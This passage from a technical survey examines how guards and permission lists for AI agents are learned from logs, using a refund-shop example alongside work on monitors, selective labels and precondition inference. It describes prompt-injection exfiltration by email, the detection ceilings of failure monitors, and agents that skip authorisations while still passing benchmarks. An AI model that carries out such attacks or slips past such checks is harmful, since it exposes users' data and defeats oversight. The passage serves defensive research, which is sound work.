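Even if the learned patterns are correct, an attacker may need only the actions that the program performs every day. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder who uses another person's account. They also expected it to miss attacks that grab a file just before a privileged program restricts access to it, because the program itself makes only ordinary calls.

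Agents are more exposed to this than sendmail was, because their ordinary work includes reading private files and sending messages. Abaev and colleagues begin with the threat of an assistant that emails confidential data to an attacker, but in their ordinary test requests the assistant also emails summaries to addresses at company.com, gmail.com and med.com. A pattern that accepts any Gmail address would also accept an attacker's, while a list of exact addresses would block every new recipient. The assistant normally reads a file and then sends an email, so that sequence alone wouldn't reveal an attack. Abaev and colleagues accept that text patterns can't reliably separate harmless instructions from hostile ones.

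*Agent-Sentry* (2026) traces every argument to its source, so its guard can distinguish an address the user typed from one the agent found in a document. It learns from runs with and without injected instructions, labels each call as allowed, blocked or ambiguous, and checks only the ambiguous ones further. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends different rules for different tools about where their arguments may come from. A search tool might accept text from an untrusted web page, while an email tool might require an address that comes from the user's request, a verified result or explicit approval.

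This is an improvement, but it helps only when the attack is visible in the data flow. In case D, the refund is unsafe even though the customer's request, the order number and the card are all genuine.

### A staging period with mistakes in it

All these methods treat the recorded behaviour as correct. AgentGuardian assumes that nothing misleading happens during staging, and suggests dropping rare inputs or having IT staff review them. Xu and Stoller likewise propose treating low-quality rules as noise, which makes rarely used permissions the most likely to be removed.

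Rarity is a poor guide to harm, however. Suppose that 5% of staging requests involve a bad habit, such as paying without a scan, and 2% involve a rare but legitimate procedure. If the learner discards anything it sees fewer than twice in 60 runs, there is an 81% chance that the allow-list includes the bad habit and a 66% chance that it omits the legitimate procedure. An attacker who knows about the filter can get past it by repeating the harmful request.

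Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, describe how permissions drift over the years as people make manual changes and leave old settings in place. The log then records the policy in actual use, which may be very different from the one managers intended. Kumar and colleagues' system translates the rules mined from the log into plain language so that managers can check them. With agents, the software also adds its own mistakes to the log. Abaev and colleagues found that smaller language models made more planning errors, which entered the traces and produced worse guards.

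A team can keep attacks out of the recording by writing all the requests itself, as Forrest and colleagues did with their 112 messages, but it may leave out things that real users do. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour both from artificial exercises and from live use. Live use gives better coverage, but someone has to make sure that no attack took place during the recording.

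*Pincer* (2026) is more cautious. It logs which files an agent used for each request and gives this history to a "digital twin", which decides on later access on the user's behalf. *Pincer* treats the history as untrusted unless the user explicitly approved each access, because an attacker may have influenced it. But the history also includes accesses that the twin allowed. If the twin gives these much weight, one early mistake could lead it to make another.

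### The case for blocking by default

Defenders of allow-lists can argue that even a flawed list limits the damage. A refund program that is allowed to call only the refund tool can't delete the customer database, even if someone manipulates it. The list also rules out most standard attacks, because an attacker can use only the actions it permits.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested whether three language models would keep to a list of permitted tools. Without any filter, the models called forbidden tools in 48.5% to 68.5% of cases, and the most effective written instructions still failed to block up to 37% of adversarial attempts. When separate software hid the forbidden tools from the models, the rate fell to zero. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument for withholding credentials. An agent can't misuse a password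 it never received, so this protection shouldn't weaken as agents become more capable.

In the tool-filtering test, though, people had supplied the list, and it was correct by definition. The result shows that enforcement outside the model works, but not whether a log can supply the right list. That probably depends on how detailed the list has to be. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates which tools an agent can see from which recipients, amounts or files it can use with them. A system can learn the permitted tools from a log fairly well, because they form a short list and it doesn't need to generalise. To learn the permitted recipients, amounts and files, it needs patterns and ranges, which is where AgentGuardian's faults appeared.

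Refusing by default also has drawbacks. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) notes that mined access rules normally decide every request. A request that matches no rule is therefore refused instead of going to a person who could judge it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls for tests to report false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, but finds that the field has no agreed criteria for doing so.

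### Measuring excess permission

Researchers have recently tried to define over-permission more precisely. *CreepScope* (2026) compares the permissions an agent can use at step $t$, written $A_t$, with the smallest set it needs at that step, $P_t^*$. The current excess is $A_t \setminus P_t^*$. Some of these permissions may be necessary later, so it also calculates the excess over everything that the remaining steps require:

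$$A_t \setminus \bigcup_{j=t}^{T} P_j^*.$$

A refund program that can still make payments after its last refund of the day has this second kind of excess. The calculation works in *CreepScope*'s simulator because the necessary permissions are known in advance. A log records only the permissions the agent used, some of which it may not have needed.

*Aletheia* (2026) uses an experiment instead of a known answer to identify unnecessary permissions. It runs a coding agent on a task with all the permissions the agent requested, then reruns the task from the same starting point with one permission removed. If the result still passes the same functional tests, the permission was probably unnecessary. This is better evidence than a usage log, but if two permissions can replace each other, removing them one at a time makes both look unnecessary, although the agent needs one of them.

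Such substitutes seem to be common. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studied the published permission tables for Google's services and for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's online services. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks had more than one minimal set of permissions, and the alternatives always authorised different operations. Rating scales often don't reflect this difference. Microsoft's, for example, gives the same level to a permission that reaches 355 operations and one that reaches 11. A log shows only the alternative the agent happened to use during staging, so the study recommends showing the others to the person who approves the permission.

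## Conditions the log does not record

The refund in case D matches the logged successes in every column, but an open chargeback made it unsafe, and the log has no column for chargebacks. Tighter permissions would not have prevented the refund, because paying €30 to a customer's card is what the refund program is for.

Let $x(s)$ be the recorded columns of a situation $s$. A guard learned from the log can use nothing else, so it must treat two situations with the same record alike:

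$$x(s) = x(s') \implies \bigl(s \in A(g) \iff s' \in A(g)\bigr).$$

A customer can open a chargeback on any card payment, so every safe card refund has an unsafe counterpart with the same record. A sound guard would have to refuse both, and therefore all card refunds, including the six in the log. So no guard of any form can both fit this log and be sound.

### A thousand refund requests

Suppose 1,000 customers request refunds, and all the requests satisfy the tightest guard. Fifty of these customers have an open chargeback. The clerk sees the bank's notices on another screen, so she declines their requests and pays the other 950 customers.

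| | No chargeback | Open chargeback | Harmful share of refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 950 | 50 | |
| Refunds the clerk pays | 950 | 0 | 0% |
| Refunds the program would pay | 950 | 50 | 5% |

After 950 successes and no failures, the rule for failure-free runs gives an estimated upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate. A program that reads only the logged columns would pay all 1,000 requests. Fifty of those refunds, or 5%, would be harmful, which is about 16 times the estimated limit.

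If each refund is for €40 and a review costs €2, the shop expects to save €2,000 on reviews and lose at most about €126 on bad refunds. It actually loses €2,000 on bad refunds, which cancels out the savings.

The 0.3% limit is correct only for requests that the clerk has approved, and testing the program on a held-back part of the log would not reveal this.

### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, studies this difficulty in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. The judge may also rely on facts that aren't in the data and that may affect whether the defendant returns.

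*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the problem as a difference between two probabilities. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $X$ the recorded facts, and $D=1$ a decision to act. A model trained on the records estimates $P(Y \mid X, D=1)$, but a program that replaces the decision-maker needs $P(Y \mid X)$. In the shop, the probability of a harmful refund is 0% by the first measure and 5% by the second. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) points out that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

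Researchers in causal inference usually make two assumptions before they estimate what would happen under a different policy:

- **Overlap**, also called positivity: for every kind of case in the record, people sometimes acted, so $P(D=1 \mid X=x) > 0$.
- **No hidden confounding**: among cases with the same record, the decision to act is unrelated to what the outcome would be, so $Y \perp D \mid X$.

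Overlap looks excellent in the shop's logged columns, because the clerk paid 95% of requests with this kind of record. But hidden confounding is severe, because she declined exactly the unsafe ones. If the shop adds a column for chargebacks, the confounding disappears but overlap fails, because she never pays a refund while a chargeback is open. The designer can then see which cases lack outcomes, but those outcomes are still missing.

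A common statistical correction weights each observed case by $1/P(D=1 \mid X)$, so that it also represents similar cases without an outcome. Here each successful refund would get a weight of $1/0.95$, so the 950 successes would represent 1,000 requests, still with no failures. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring hidden confounding in this way leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

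If the shop knows that the clerk declined 50 of the 1,000 requests, it can conclude only that the failure rate for paying everyone lies between 0% and 5%, depending on how many of the 50 were unsafe. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only partial answers when a decision-maker sees more than the record contains. It obtains exact answers only under strict overlap and the assumption of no hidden confounding.

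Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers to compare a model with people. Such differences could help the shop if it assigned requests to clerks at random and one clerk never checked the bank's notices. Her records would show about 5% of refunds going wrong, and her colleagues' records would show none. If every clerk checks the notices, the records contain no such difference.

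### Facts that nobody recorded

An unrecorded fact can hide a risk or, worse, lead a model to rank cases in roughly the wrong order. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this in models that ranked heart patients. The models used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to predict which patients would need a stent or bypass within ten days. They could learn outcomes only from patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterization, an invasive test.

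AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Three models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterized patients, but only 0.381 to 0.478 among patients who had not been sent for testing.

Some heart disease doesn't appear on an ECG. After a normal ECG, doctors usually order the invasive test only if something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG is therefore often a sign of hidden disease, and the model learns to treat it as one.

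Schubert and colleagues also built a simulation of this process. At the weakest ECG signal, its rules send 81.5% of patients with hidden disease for testing, but only 13.5% of the others. If 20% of all patients have hidden disease, the simulation's probabilities imply these risks of having either kind of disease:

| | Weakest ECG signal | Strongest ECG signal |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 62% | 48% |
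| Untested patients | 10% | 48% |

A model that learned the first row perfectly would give the wrong ranking for the second.

The real comparison is harder to interpret than the simulation because nobody knew which untested patients had blocked arteries. Schubert and colleagues instead used serious heart events within 30 days, which can have other causes. But on this same substitute measure, models trained on types of heart attack that appear on an ECG scored 0.680 to 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. The substitute alone therefore probably doesn't explain the reversal.

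The shop could make the same mistake if the clerk paid refunds above €500 only after phoning the customer. The log would show no failures among large refunds and perhaps a few among small ones. Because the log does not record the calls, a learner trained on it would rate large refunds as the safest to automate.

### Facts lost from the log

Sometimes the decisive fact was available, but someone shortened or masked the record before the learner received it. El Yadouni and Li describe logs that omit tool outputs. In such logs, an agent's chargeback lookup would look the same whether the answer was "none" or "open".

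*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models that answer a set of questions about a coding agent's proposed action, such as whether it permanently deletes data. Cutting actions longer than 16 KiB (roughly 16,000 characters) to that length reduced recall, the share of hazards detected, by between 9 and 39 percentage points in 19 of 21 models. With fuller descriptions of the rules, recall fell from 100% to exactly 65.2% in ten models. The test used only 20 long actions, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But the identical scores suggest that the missed hazards were in the removed text, where no model could have found them.

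It is hard to know in advance which parts of a log can be discarded. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to warn when a language-model agent was about to fail. They scored the monitors by AUPRC, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a monitor ranks true failures above other cases. Removing the results of actions from browser traces reduced the score from 0.883 to 0.679. In command-line traces, removing the results didn't lower the score, but removing the status of each step reduced it from 0.550 to 0.444. A company that chose its log format after studying browser agents could easily discard the step status, which mattered for command-line agents.

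### Harm that the success label misses

A log can also contain every fact about the situation and still mark a harmful action as a success. De-Arteaga and colleagues used data from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which of more than 15,000 calls a year need investigation. For investigated calls, the outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within 730 days, but call workers consider a broader set of risks and harms. If a child suffered harm but stayed at home, a learner that used placement as its only label would count the case as a good outcome.

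Other harms can be measured, but only after a delay. Suppose the shop pays ten refunds a day and logs each as a success that evening, but the bank can take up to 60 days to report a dispute. Of the 950 successes in the log, the latest 600 could still be disputed. That leaves 350 old enough to count, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 0.3% to about 0.9%. Waiting solves this problem if someone also matches the bank's report to the original refund, but it won't reveal a harm that nobody measures, such as a skipped authorisation that makes no difference to the final state of the database.

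### Logging refusals and what the clerk saw

The easiest way to improve the shop's log would be to add a row for each refusal. From those 50 rows, a designer could get the range of 0% to 5%, which is a much better warning than a log of only successful payments. The rows would also resemble the 950 payments in every column, so the designer could see that the clerk was either inconsistent or using a fact that the log lacked.

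Recording a reason for each refusal would help the designer tell these explanations apart. The designer would know which column to add if the clerk wrote "dispute open at bank" 50 times, but would learn almost nothing from "not eligible". The clerk writes the reason after she has decided, so even a clear one can't serve as a guard by itself. The program needs its own access to the bank's notices before it pays.

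Once the log has a chargeback column, refusals can also replace some of the missing outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate how often people act on each kind of case. Where that probability is below 5%, they treat the refusal as the correct answer and add it to the training data. For the shop, this adds 50 useful negative examples, because the column separates the requests that clerks never pay from others with the same record. Without the column, those 50 refusals would belong to a group that clerks pay 95% of the time, and the method would not add them.

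On the actual hotline data, the method did not change the model's overall accuracy, probably because there were few cases that call workers consistently rejected. It helped much more on partly artificial data, in which De-Arteaga and colleagues had made consistent rejections common and correct by design. They acknowledge that the method does not solve the problem of facts that people can see but that are missing from the data. If workers shared a prejudice, the method would also learn it as easily as it learns their expertise.

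Clerks don't always know or write down their real reasons, so the shop could also record which screens they opened and what each screen displayed. This would capture the bank's notice even if nobody mentioned it. But it would also capture many lookups made out of habit, like the redundant one behind the claim that El Yadouni and Li withdrew. Clerks also notice things that never appear on a screen, such as a caller's hesitation on the phone.

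The shop could then test whether its logged columns are sufficient by showing the clerk only those columns for old requests and asking her to decide again. If she pays requests she once declined, or asks to see the bank's notices, the columns don't contain enough information for her decisions. A program that reads the same columns will lack that information too.

### Checking whether the observations are sufficient

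*Compiling Sufficient Governance Context from Declared Losses and Reachable States* (Besanson, 2026) turns this test into a calculation. The designer lists the possible situations, the attributes a program could observe, and a rule that gives the correct verdict in each situation. A set of attributes is sufficient if any two possible situations that agree on all of them have the same verdict. Otherwise, the calculation returns a pair of situations as a counterexample.

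For the shop, one such pair is a €30 card refund with a chargeback open and the same refund without one. Adding the chargeback column removes that pair. The calculation can also identify unnecessary columns. Here, the amount and payment type are unnecessary because days since delivery, the scan and the chargeback are enough to apply the true rule.

Checking attributes one at a time can give the wrong answer about which ones the program needs. If two fields always agree, such as the bank's dispute notice and the payment company's dispute flag, the program can do without either one, but not without both. Besanson found a less obvious example in a constructed model of a coding and cloud agent, with ten attributes and 15,120 possible situations. Six attributes were individually indispensable, but the six together were insufficient because the program also needed to know either the code branch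 or the environment it was working in. In all three of Besanson's test domains, the attributes that a hand-written policy used were insufficient.

These domains were artificial, and the guarantee covers only the situations that the designer has listed. If nobody at the shop thinks of chargebacks, none of the listed situations will include them, and the old columns will appear sufficient in the calculation. The method is good at finding known dangers that the available data can't reveal, but the shop would still have to learn of unknown dangers from its clerks, its refusals or a failure.

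### A ceiling on what any monitor can detect

When only some dangers are visible, it is possible to calculate how well the best possible monitor could do. Huang and colleagues call a coming failure hidden if the run so far looks statistically the same as a run that isn't about to fail. Let $\pi$ be the share of failures that are visible and $r$ the share of all cases that are failures. The best monitor ranks every visible failure first. Among the cases that remain, a share $q = r(1-\pi)/(1-\pi r)$ are hidden failures, which it can only mix randomly with the safe cases. Its AUPRC therefore can't exceed

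$$\pi + (1-\pi)\,q + \pi q(1-q)\ln\frac{1}{\pi r}.$$

With 5% unsafe requests, as in the shop, the formula gives these ceilings:

| Share of unsafe requests that are visible | Highest possible AUPRC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Half | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.92 |
| All | 1.00 |

The shop is in the first row if chargebacks are unrelated to the logged columns. In that case, any rule that refuses some of the 1,000 requests will, on average, turn away 19 good customers for each harmful refund it stops. A stricter guard refuses more requests, but the average ratio stays the same.

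The ceiling is more useful for interpreting a good score than a bad one. One of Huang and colleagues' monitors scored 0.900 on browser tasks, which is possible only if at least 78% of the failures were visible. Another scored 0.533 on coding tasks, which requires at least 43% to have been visible. A better monitor might have found the other 57%, so the low score doesn't show that they were hidden. Huang and colleagues use the formula only as a diagnostic and don't claim to know the true share of visible failures.

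A guard on an irreversible action, such as a payment, also needs evidence before the action happens. Evidence that appears afterwards is useful only for correcting the log. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to about 10%, the browser monitor flagged 28.7% of failed runs, but it flagged only 0.7% of failed runs before the last few steps.

### Calls that nobody can judge from the call alone

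Beno's dataset includes actions that even a careful reader can't classify. For example, if a coding agent proposes to send code to a repository named "origin", a reader may not be able to tell from the command alone whether the repository belongs to the project or to someone else. Beno allows the label "unknown" for seven kinds of missing evidence. In a separate test, he gives the models trusted facts about the project that can resolve some of these cases.

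Labeling some actions in a log "unknown" is better than forcing every action into "safe" or "unsafe". But Beno leaves the unknown cases out of his accuracy figures, so the best models' recall of over 98% applies only to actions that a reader could judge. Just 1.5% of the labels in his final test were unknown or excluded, though the actions were synthetic and the share in real use could be quite different.

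*LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls against a formal policy, stops any call whose effect it can't determine. In tests, it stopped 5,792 calls for this reason. Almost half were general shell commands, which can do nearly anything, and most of the others were financial trades and changes to telecom records. *LEANGUARD* also allowed 18 activations of mobile roaming because the simulator reported that the line was abroad. An automated judge objected to these activations without taking that fact into account.

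Such a system can often do better than refuse if it can obtain another observation. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a database whose main server has stopped answering queries. If the server has crashed, promoting a replica restores the service. If a network fault has cut off a healthy server, promotion leaves two servers both acting as the main one. The failed queries look the same in both situations, and asking more language models to study them adds no information. A separate management connection or the record of which server currently holds control may distinguish the two situations.

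He and Yu's system permits a change only if it would be safe under every explanation that the evidence hasn't ruled out. Otherwise, it runs a harmless check. In an early trial without these checks, strict verification blocked every unsafe action in 40 cases, but it also blocked the repair in all 19 incidents that needed one.

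## Failures and deliberate tests as evidence

The shop's six successes fit 16 guards, and one failure can halve that number. If a clerk pays the refund in case C (€40, day 5, not scanned, card) and the shop loses the money, only the eight guards that require a scan remain.

Most failures are less informative. A failure rules out fewer guards when it breaks more conditions. Suppose the failed refund was for €500 on a voucher purchase, 60 days after delivery, with no scan. Only the guard "always" accepts that refund, so the failure rules out only that guard.

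| Failed refund | Conditions it breaks | Guards it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| €40, day 5, not scanned, card (case C) | 1 | 8 |
| €40, day 5, not scanned, voucher | 2 | 4 |
| €40, day 60, not scanned, voucher | 3 | 2 |
| €500, day 60, not scanned, voucher | 4 | 1 |
| €30, day 4, scanned, card (case D) | 0 | 16 |

A failure in case D leaves no guard. If the failure is labeled correctly, the shop then knows that its list of conditions or its columns are inadequate, which no number of successes could have shown.

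A success that breaks several conditions shows that none of them is necessary, but a failure that breaks several shows only that at least one is. A failure that breaks a single condition shows that this condition is necessary. Patrick Winston called such an example a near miss in his 1970 doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, which dealt with structures made of toy blocks. For example, if two uprights and a lintel form an arch only when the uprights stand apart, the same blocks with the uprights touching are a near miss. The lecture notes *A Blocks World Learning Example* summarise his procedure, which starts from one known example, generalises the description to include the other examples, then restricts it to exclude the near misses.

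Winston's method relies on a teacher who already understands the concept and can choose good examples, but no such teacher selects the cases in a log. If clerks give one refund in 500 for an unscanned item, the shop would need 1,497 refunds for a 95% chance of recording at least one such case.

Failures also give little help to a shop that uses the tightest guard, because that guard already refuses requests like case C. To drop an unnecessary condition, the shop needs a success outside the old limits, and running a test is the quickest way to get one.

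### Changing one attribute at a time

The shop can start from a refund that went well, such as refund 3 in the log (€50, day 7, scanned, card), and change one attribute per test.

| Test | Change | Result | Is the condition necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amount raised to €500 | safe | no |
| 2 | refund delayed to day 60 | unsafe | yes |
| 3 | item not scanned | unsafe | yes |
| 4 | payment by voucher | safe | no |

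These four tests leave one of the 16 guards, "scanned back, and 1 to 14 days since delivery". No plan could guarantee getting down to one guard in fewer tests, because each test has two possible results, and at least one of them leaves half or more of the remaining guards.

The figure of 14 days still comes from the log. Since day 14 was safe and day 60 was not, the last safe day could be any of the 46 days from 14 to 59. If the shop tests a day near the middle of the remaining range each time, it tries days 37 (unsafe), 25 (safe), 31 (unsafe), and then 28, 29 and 30 (all safe), which gives the correct limit of 30 days. Six tests are always enough, because $2^6 = 64$ is more than 46. The shop would need to test the lower end of each of the two ranges separately, for example with a €1 refund and a refund on the day of delivery.

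The choice of test values matters a lot. If test 2 had used day 20, the refund would have been safe, and a learner restricted to the 16 guards would have dropped the day condition. It would then pay a refund on day 200. Test 1 likewise gives no direct evidence about a refund of €5,000.

Four of the ten tests fail: the unscanned item and days 60, 37 and 31. If these were real €50 refunds, the shop would lose €200. Searching upward from day 15, one day at a time, would take 17 tests to find the day limit instead of seven, but only one would fail instead of three. The slower search is better when failures cost much more than extra tests.

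The method also depends on four assumptions.

For single tests to work, the true rule must be a list of conditions joined by "and". If the shop lets customers keep cheap items, a successful test without a scan will make the learner drop the scan condition, just as a logged €8 refund removed it from the tightest guard. Two changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. With 20 conditions, a shop needs 20 single tests, another 190 to try every pair, and more than a million to try every combination. *Dynamic Inference of Likely Data Preconditions over Predicates by Tree Learning* (Sankaranarayanan, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2008) describes a technique for computer programs that derives a test from every feasible combination of conditions. This would be practical for the shop's four conditions but not for 20.

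The results must be free of noise. If the shop misjudges each test with a probability of 5%, it has a 40% chance of making at least one error in ten tests. Running each test three times and taking the majority result reduces this to 7% but requires 20 more runs.

The shop must be able to reset the environment. It can't refund the same order twice, so each test needs a fresh order in the same state the last one started in.

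Finally, someone has to judge the outcome. A transfer on day 31 goes through as smoothly as one on day 30, so the shop can't learn from the payment system which was unsafe. If the judge is the manager who set the limit, asking her for it would be quicker. Tests are most useful when nobody knows the rule but anyone can recognise a failure, such as a program crash.

### Adding features when two cases look alike

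Program code satisfies these assumptions better than a shop does, because a computer can run a procedure thousands of times and restore its memory after each run. Padhi, Sharma and Millstein (2016), in *Data-Driven Precondition Inference with Learned Features*, introduced PIE, a tool that learns preconditions from such runs:

1. It runs the procedure on test inputs and separates the good inputs, which give an acceptable result, from the bad ones.
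2. It describes each input by its features, which are yes-or-no tests such as "$x > 0$".
3. If a good input and a bad one have the same features, it synthesises a new feature that separates them.
4. It learns a Boolean formula over the features that accepts the good inputs and rejects the bad ones.

The third step was the main advance, because earlier methods needed someone to supply all the features beforehand, much as Daikon needs its templates. Padhi and colleagues used PIE to infer preconditions for library functions in the OCaml programming language without reading the functions' code.

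Suppose the shop's only features are "scanned" and "paid by card". A safe refund on day 20 and an unsafe one on day 60 look identical if both customers paid by card and returned their items. PIE could add the feature "at most 40 days since delivery", but any limit from 20 to 59 days would separate the two refunds equally well. The shop would need more tests to find the true limit.

This flexibility can hide a missing column. The refund in case D has the same two features as all six successes. If it fails, the learner can still separate it from them by inventing the feature "not day 4", because no logged success took place on that day. The new guard fits all seven refunds, but it turns away every customer on day 4 and pays the next customer with an open chargeback on day 5. None of the original 16 guards would have fit all seven refunds, so the designer would have seen that something was wrong.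 A person may need to approve each feature that a learner invents.

*ALIVE-INFER* (Menendez and Nagarakatte, 2017) applied a similar method to compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler often replaces a few instructions with more efficient ones, and the replacement is valid only under a precondition. ALIVE-INFER generates examples where a replacement is valid and others where it isn't, then adds conditions until they separate the two groups. The precondition is similar to a guard on an automated action, since the compiler applies the replacement wherever the precondition holds. Developers usually correct a faulty replacement by making its precondition stricter.

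### Searching for counterexamples

Proviso, which Angello Astorga and colleagues presented in *Learning stateful preconditions modulo a test generator* (2019), generates new tests as it learns, whereas PIE learns from whatever tests it receives. Proviso's learner proposes a precondition, and a test generator looks for a counterexample, either an input that the precondition accepts but that makes the program crash, or an input that the precondition rejects but that the program would handle normally. The learner adds the counterexample to its data and proposes another precondition, and this repeats until the generator finds no more counterexamples.

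In *Learning Frameworks for Program Synthesis*, Saha (2019) explains why a test generator serves as the teacher. A verification engine could in principle prove that a precondition is right, but it is inefficient, doesn't scale well and needs extra information about the program's loops. A test generator avoids these problems, but a counterexample may exist even if the generator doesn't find one.

Dinella and colleagues compared their own approach with Proviso and Daikon on 39 methods from NetBigInteger, a C# project for large-integer arithmetic. Their approach rewrites the original code as a precondition, adding a check wherever a test makes the code crash.

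| Tool | Safe | Maximal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daikon | 25 | 10 | 6 |
| Proviso | 37 | 34 | 34 |
| Dinella and colleagues' method | 34 | 32 | 32 |

"Safe" and "maximal" here mean sound and complete, with "crash" in place of "harm". Pex, a tool that generates test inputs by analysing code, checked each precondition for both properties. A precondition counted as safe if Pex found no input that the precondition accepted but that caused a crash, and as maximal if Pex found no input that the precondition rejected but that ran without crashing.

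The difference between six and 34 could have more than one cause. Daikon uses only runs that end normally and receives only one batch of tests, while the other two learn from crashes and also request more tests. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from having failures and how much from choosing the tests.

The gap between 34 and 32 shows even less about the two learners. Dinella and colleagues used a different test generator, EvoSuite, and attribute all seven of their method's errors to inputs that EvoSuite missed. They used only one project because they had to translate it from C# to Java by hand.

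Their larger collection of Java methods gives better evidence for repeated testing. After the first round of checks was in place, EvoSuite found new crashes in 2,198 methods, by their count almost a third of the methods that accept some inputs and reject others. The later rounds found 4,517 additional crashes.

### The value of choosing the tests

Menguy, Bardin and colleagues, in *Automated Program Analysis* (2022), come closer to isolating the effect of choosing tests. Their tool, PreCA, starts with a list of possible conditions. When a test succeeds, PreCA deletes every condition the test violated. When a test fails, PreCA records that at least one of the violated conditions is necessary. It then chooses a next test that will narrow the possibilities whether the test succeeds or fails.

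PreCA found the weakest precondition, which is both sound and complete, for 46 of 50 C functions, with up to five minutes for each. The same learner with 100 random tests found it for only 30 on average. One function, which searches an array for any of the values in another, shows why random tests can miss the rule. The first array's address must be valid only if its length is above zero, and the second's must be valid only if both lengths are above zero. PreCA found this rule with 45 tests, while Daikon and PIE both got it wrong with 100 random ones.

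Tests chosen for one learner don't always suit another. With an hour for each function, PIE found an average of 17.7 of the 50 preconditions from random tests and 28.4 from random tests combined with PreCA's. With PreCA's tests alone, it found only five. PreCA chooses tests to resolve its own remaining uncertainty, and a different learner may also need ordinary examples.

PreCA is guaranteed to find the weakest precondition if its list of conditions can express the true rule and every test has a definite result. If the results fit no combination of its conditions, it reports a "collapse". If a test times out, PreCA records the result as unknown and treats it like a failure, which keeps the precondition sound but may make it too strict. A shop could treat test refunds the same way while the bank can still dispute them.

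This approach has two problems for refunds. First, PreCA can compare numbers with zero or with each other, but it can't express a limit such as "30 days". Menguy and colleagues explain that they have no reason to prefer one constant to another, and that adding all of them would make the list far too long. Second, PreCA can return an incorrect precondition when the list can't express the true rule, as it did for one of the two such functions among the 50.

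PreCA's accuracy also fell when a failure meant an unwanted result instead of a crash. An unsafe refund is this kind of failure. With requirements such as "the returned number must be positive", PreCA found the weakest precondition in 18 of 44 tasks and a sound but overly strict one in another seven.

Even a correct guard can be hard for people to check. One division function requires that the divisor exist and not be zero. Proviso's version of this rule is correct, but it compares the divisor's sign with the result of an irrelevant function that happens to match it at zero. Dinella and colleagues asked 44 people to classify inputs using different preconditions. Those who read Proviso's were right 80% of the time, compared with 89% for those who read the version based on the original code. This difference probably matters to a shop that wants its clerks to review a learned guard.

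### Comparing an agent's failures with its successes

Language-model agents fail often during development, so their designers can collect failures without waiting for accidents in real use. *SkillGen* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used such failures to write skills, which are readable instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent receives with its task.

SkillGen first runs the agent on a set of tasks without a skill. For each failed run, it finds the most similar successful run and checks that both tasks are of the same type. A language model then describes what the agent did in the successful run but not in the failed one, such as running a validation step. If SkillGen had only successful runs, that step would be recorded among many unnecessary ones, with nothing to show that it mattered.

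SkillGen drafts a skill from these comparisons and runs the agent on a separate set of tasks with and without the skill. A repair is a task that fails without the skill and succeeds with it, and a regression is the opposite. SkillGen keeps the best of up to eight drafts, but only if its repairs exceed its regressions by at least two tasks and by at least 5% of the set.

On new tasks, the average accuracy of eight models rose by 3.27 to 10.08 percentage points. Accuracy improved in 50 of the 80 combinations of model and benchmark, stayed the same in 25 and fell in five. Some of the 25 stayed the same because SkillGen had rejected the skill.

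These are good results for improving an agent's average performance, but SkillGen's comparisons provide weaker evidence than near misses. The two runs come from different tasks and may differ in many steps, so the language model has to guess which difference caused the failure. The acceptance test also gives repairs and regressions equal weight. On a set of 30 tasks, a skill with ten repairs and two regressions would pass easily, even if the regressions were irreversible payments. One skill that passed later produced 51 repairs and 57 regressions on 255 new household tasks.

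SkillGen also learns from the benchmark's definition of success. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, the five models whose skills passed the acceptance test gained an average of 5.3 points. But Cao and colleagues found that many successful runs on τ-bench break the rules. A skill that copies successful runs might therefore teach an agent to skip an authorisation that the benchmark doesn't check.

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) suggests that failures are useful mainly as a supplement to successes. It built skills from collections of runs in which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% succeeded. Household tasks benefited most from collections with many failures, because failed attempts often revealed invalid actions and dead ends. Spreadsheet and programming tasks did better with mostly successful runs. Collections of only failures gave the worst results overall.

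One of the prompts in *SkillRL* (2026) gives a language model only failed runs and asks for new skills. Each skill must include a field called "when_to_apply", which amounts to a guard in ordinary language. Without successful runs for comparison, the model can easily write a condition that would have prevented the failures but would also block much of the agent's normal work.

### Failures with the wrong label or cause

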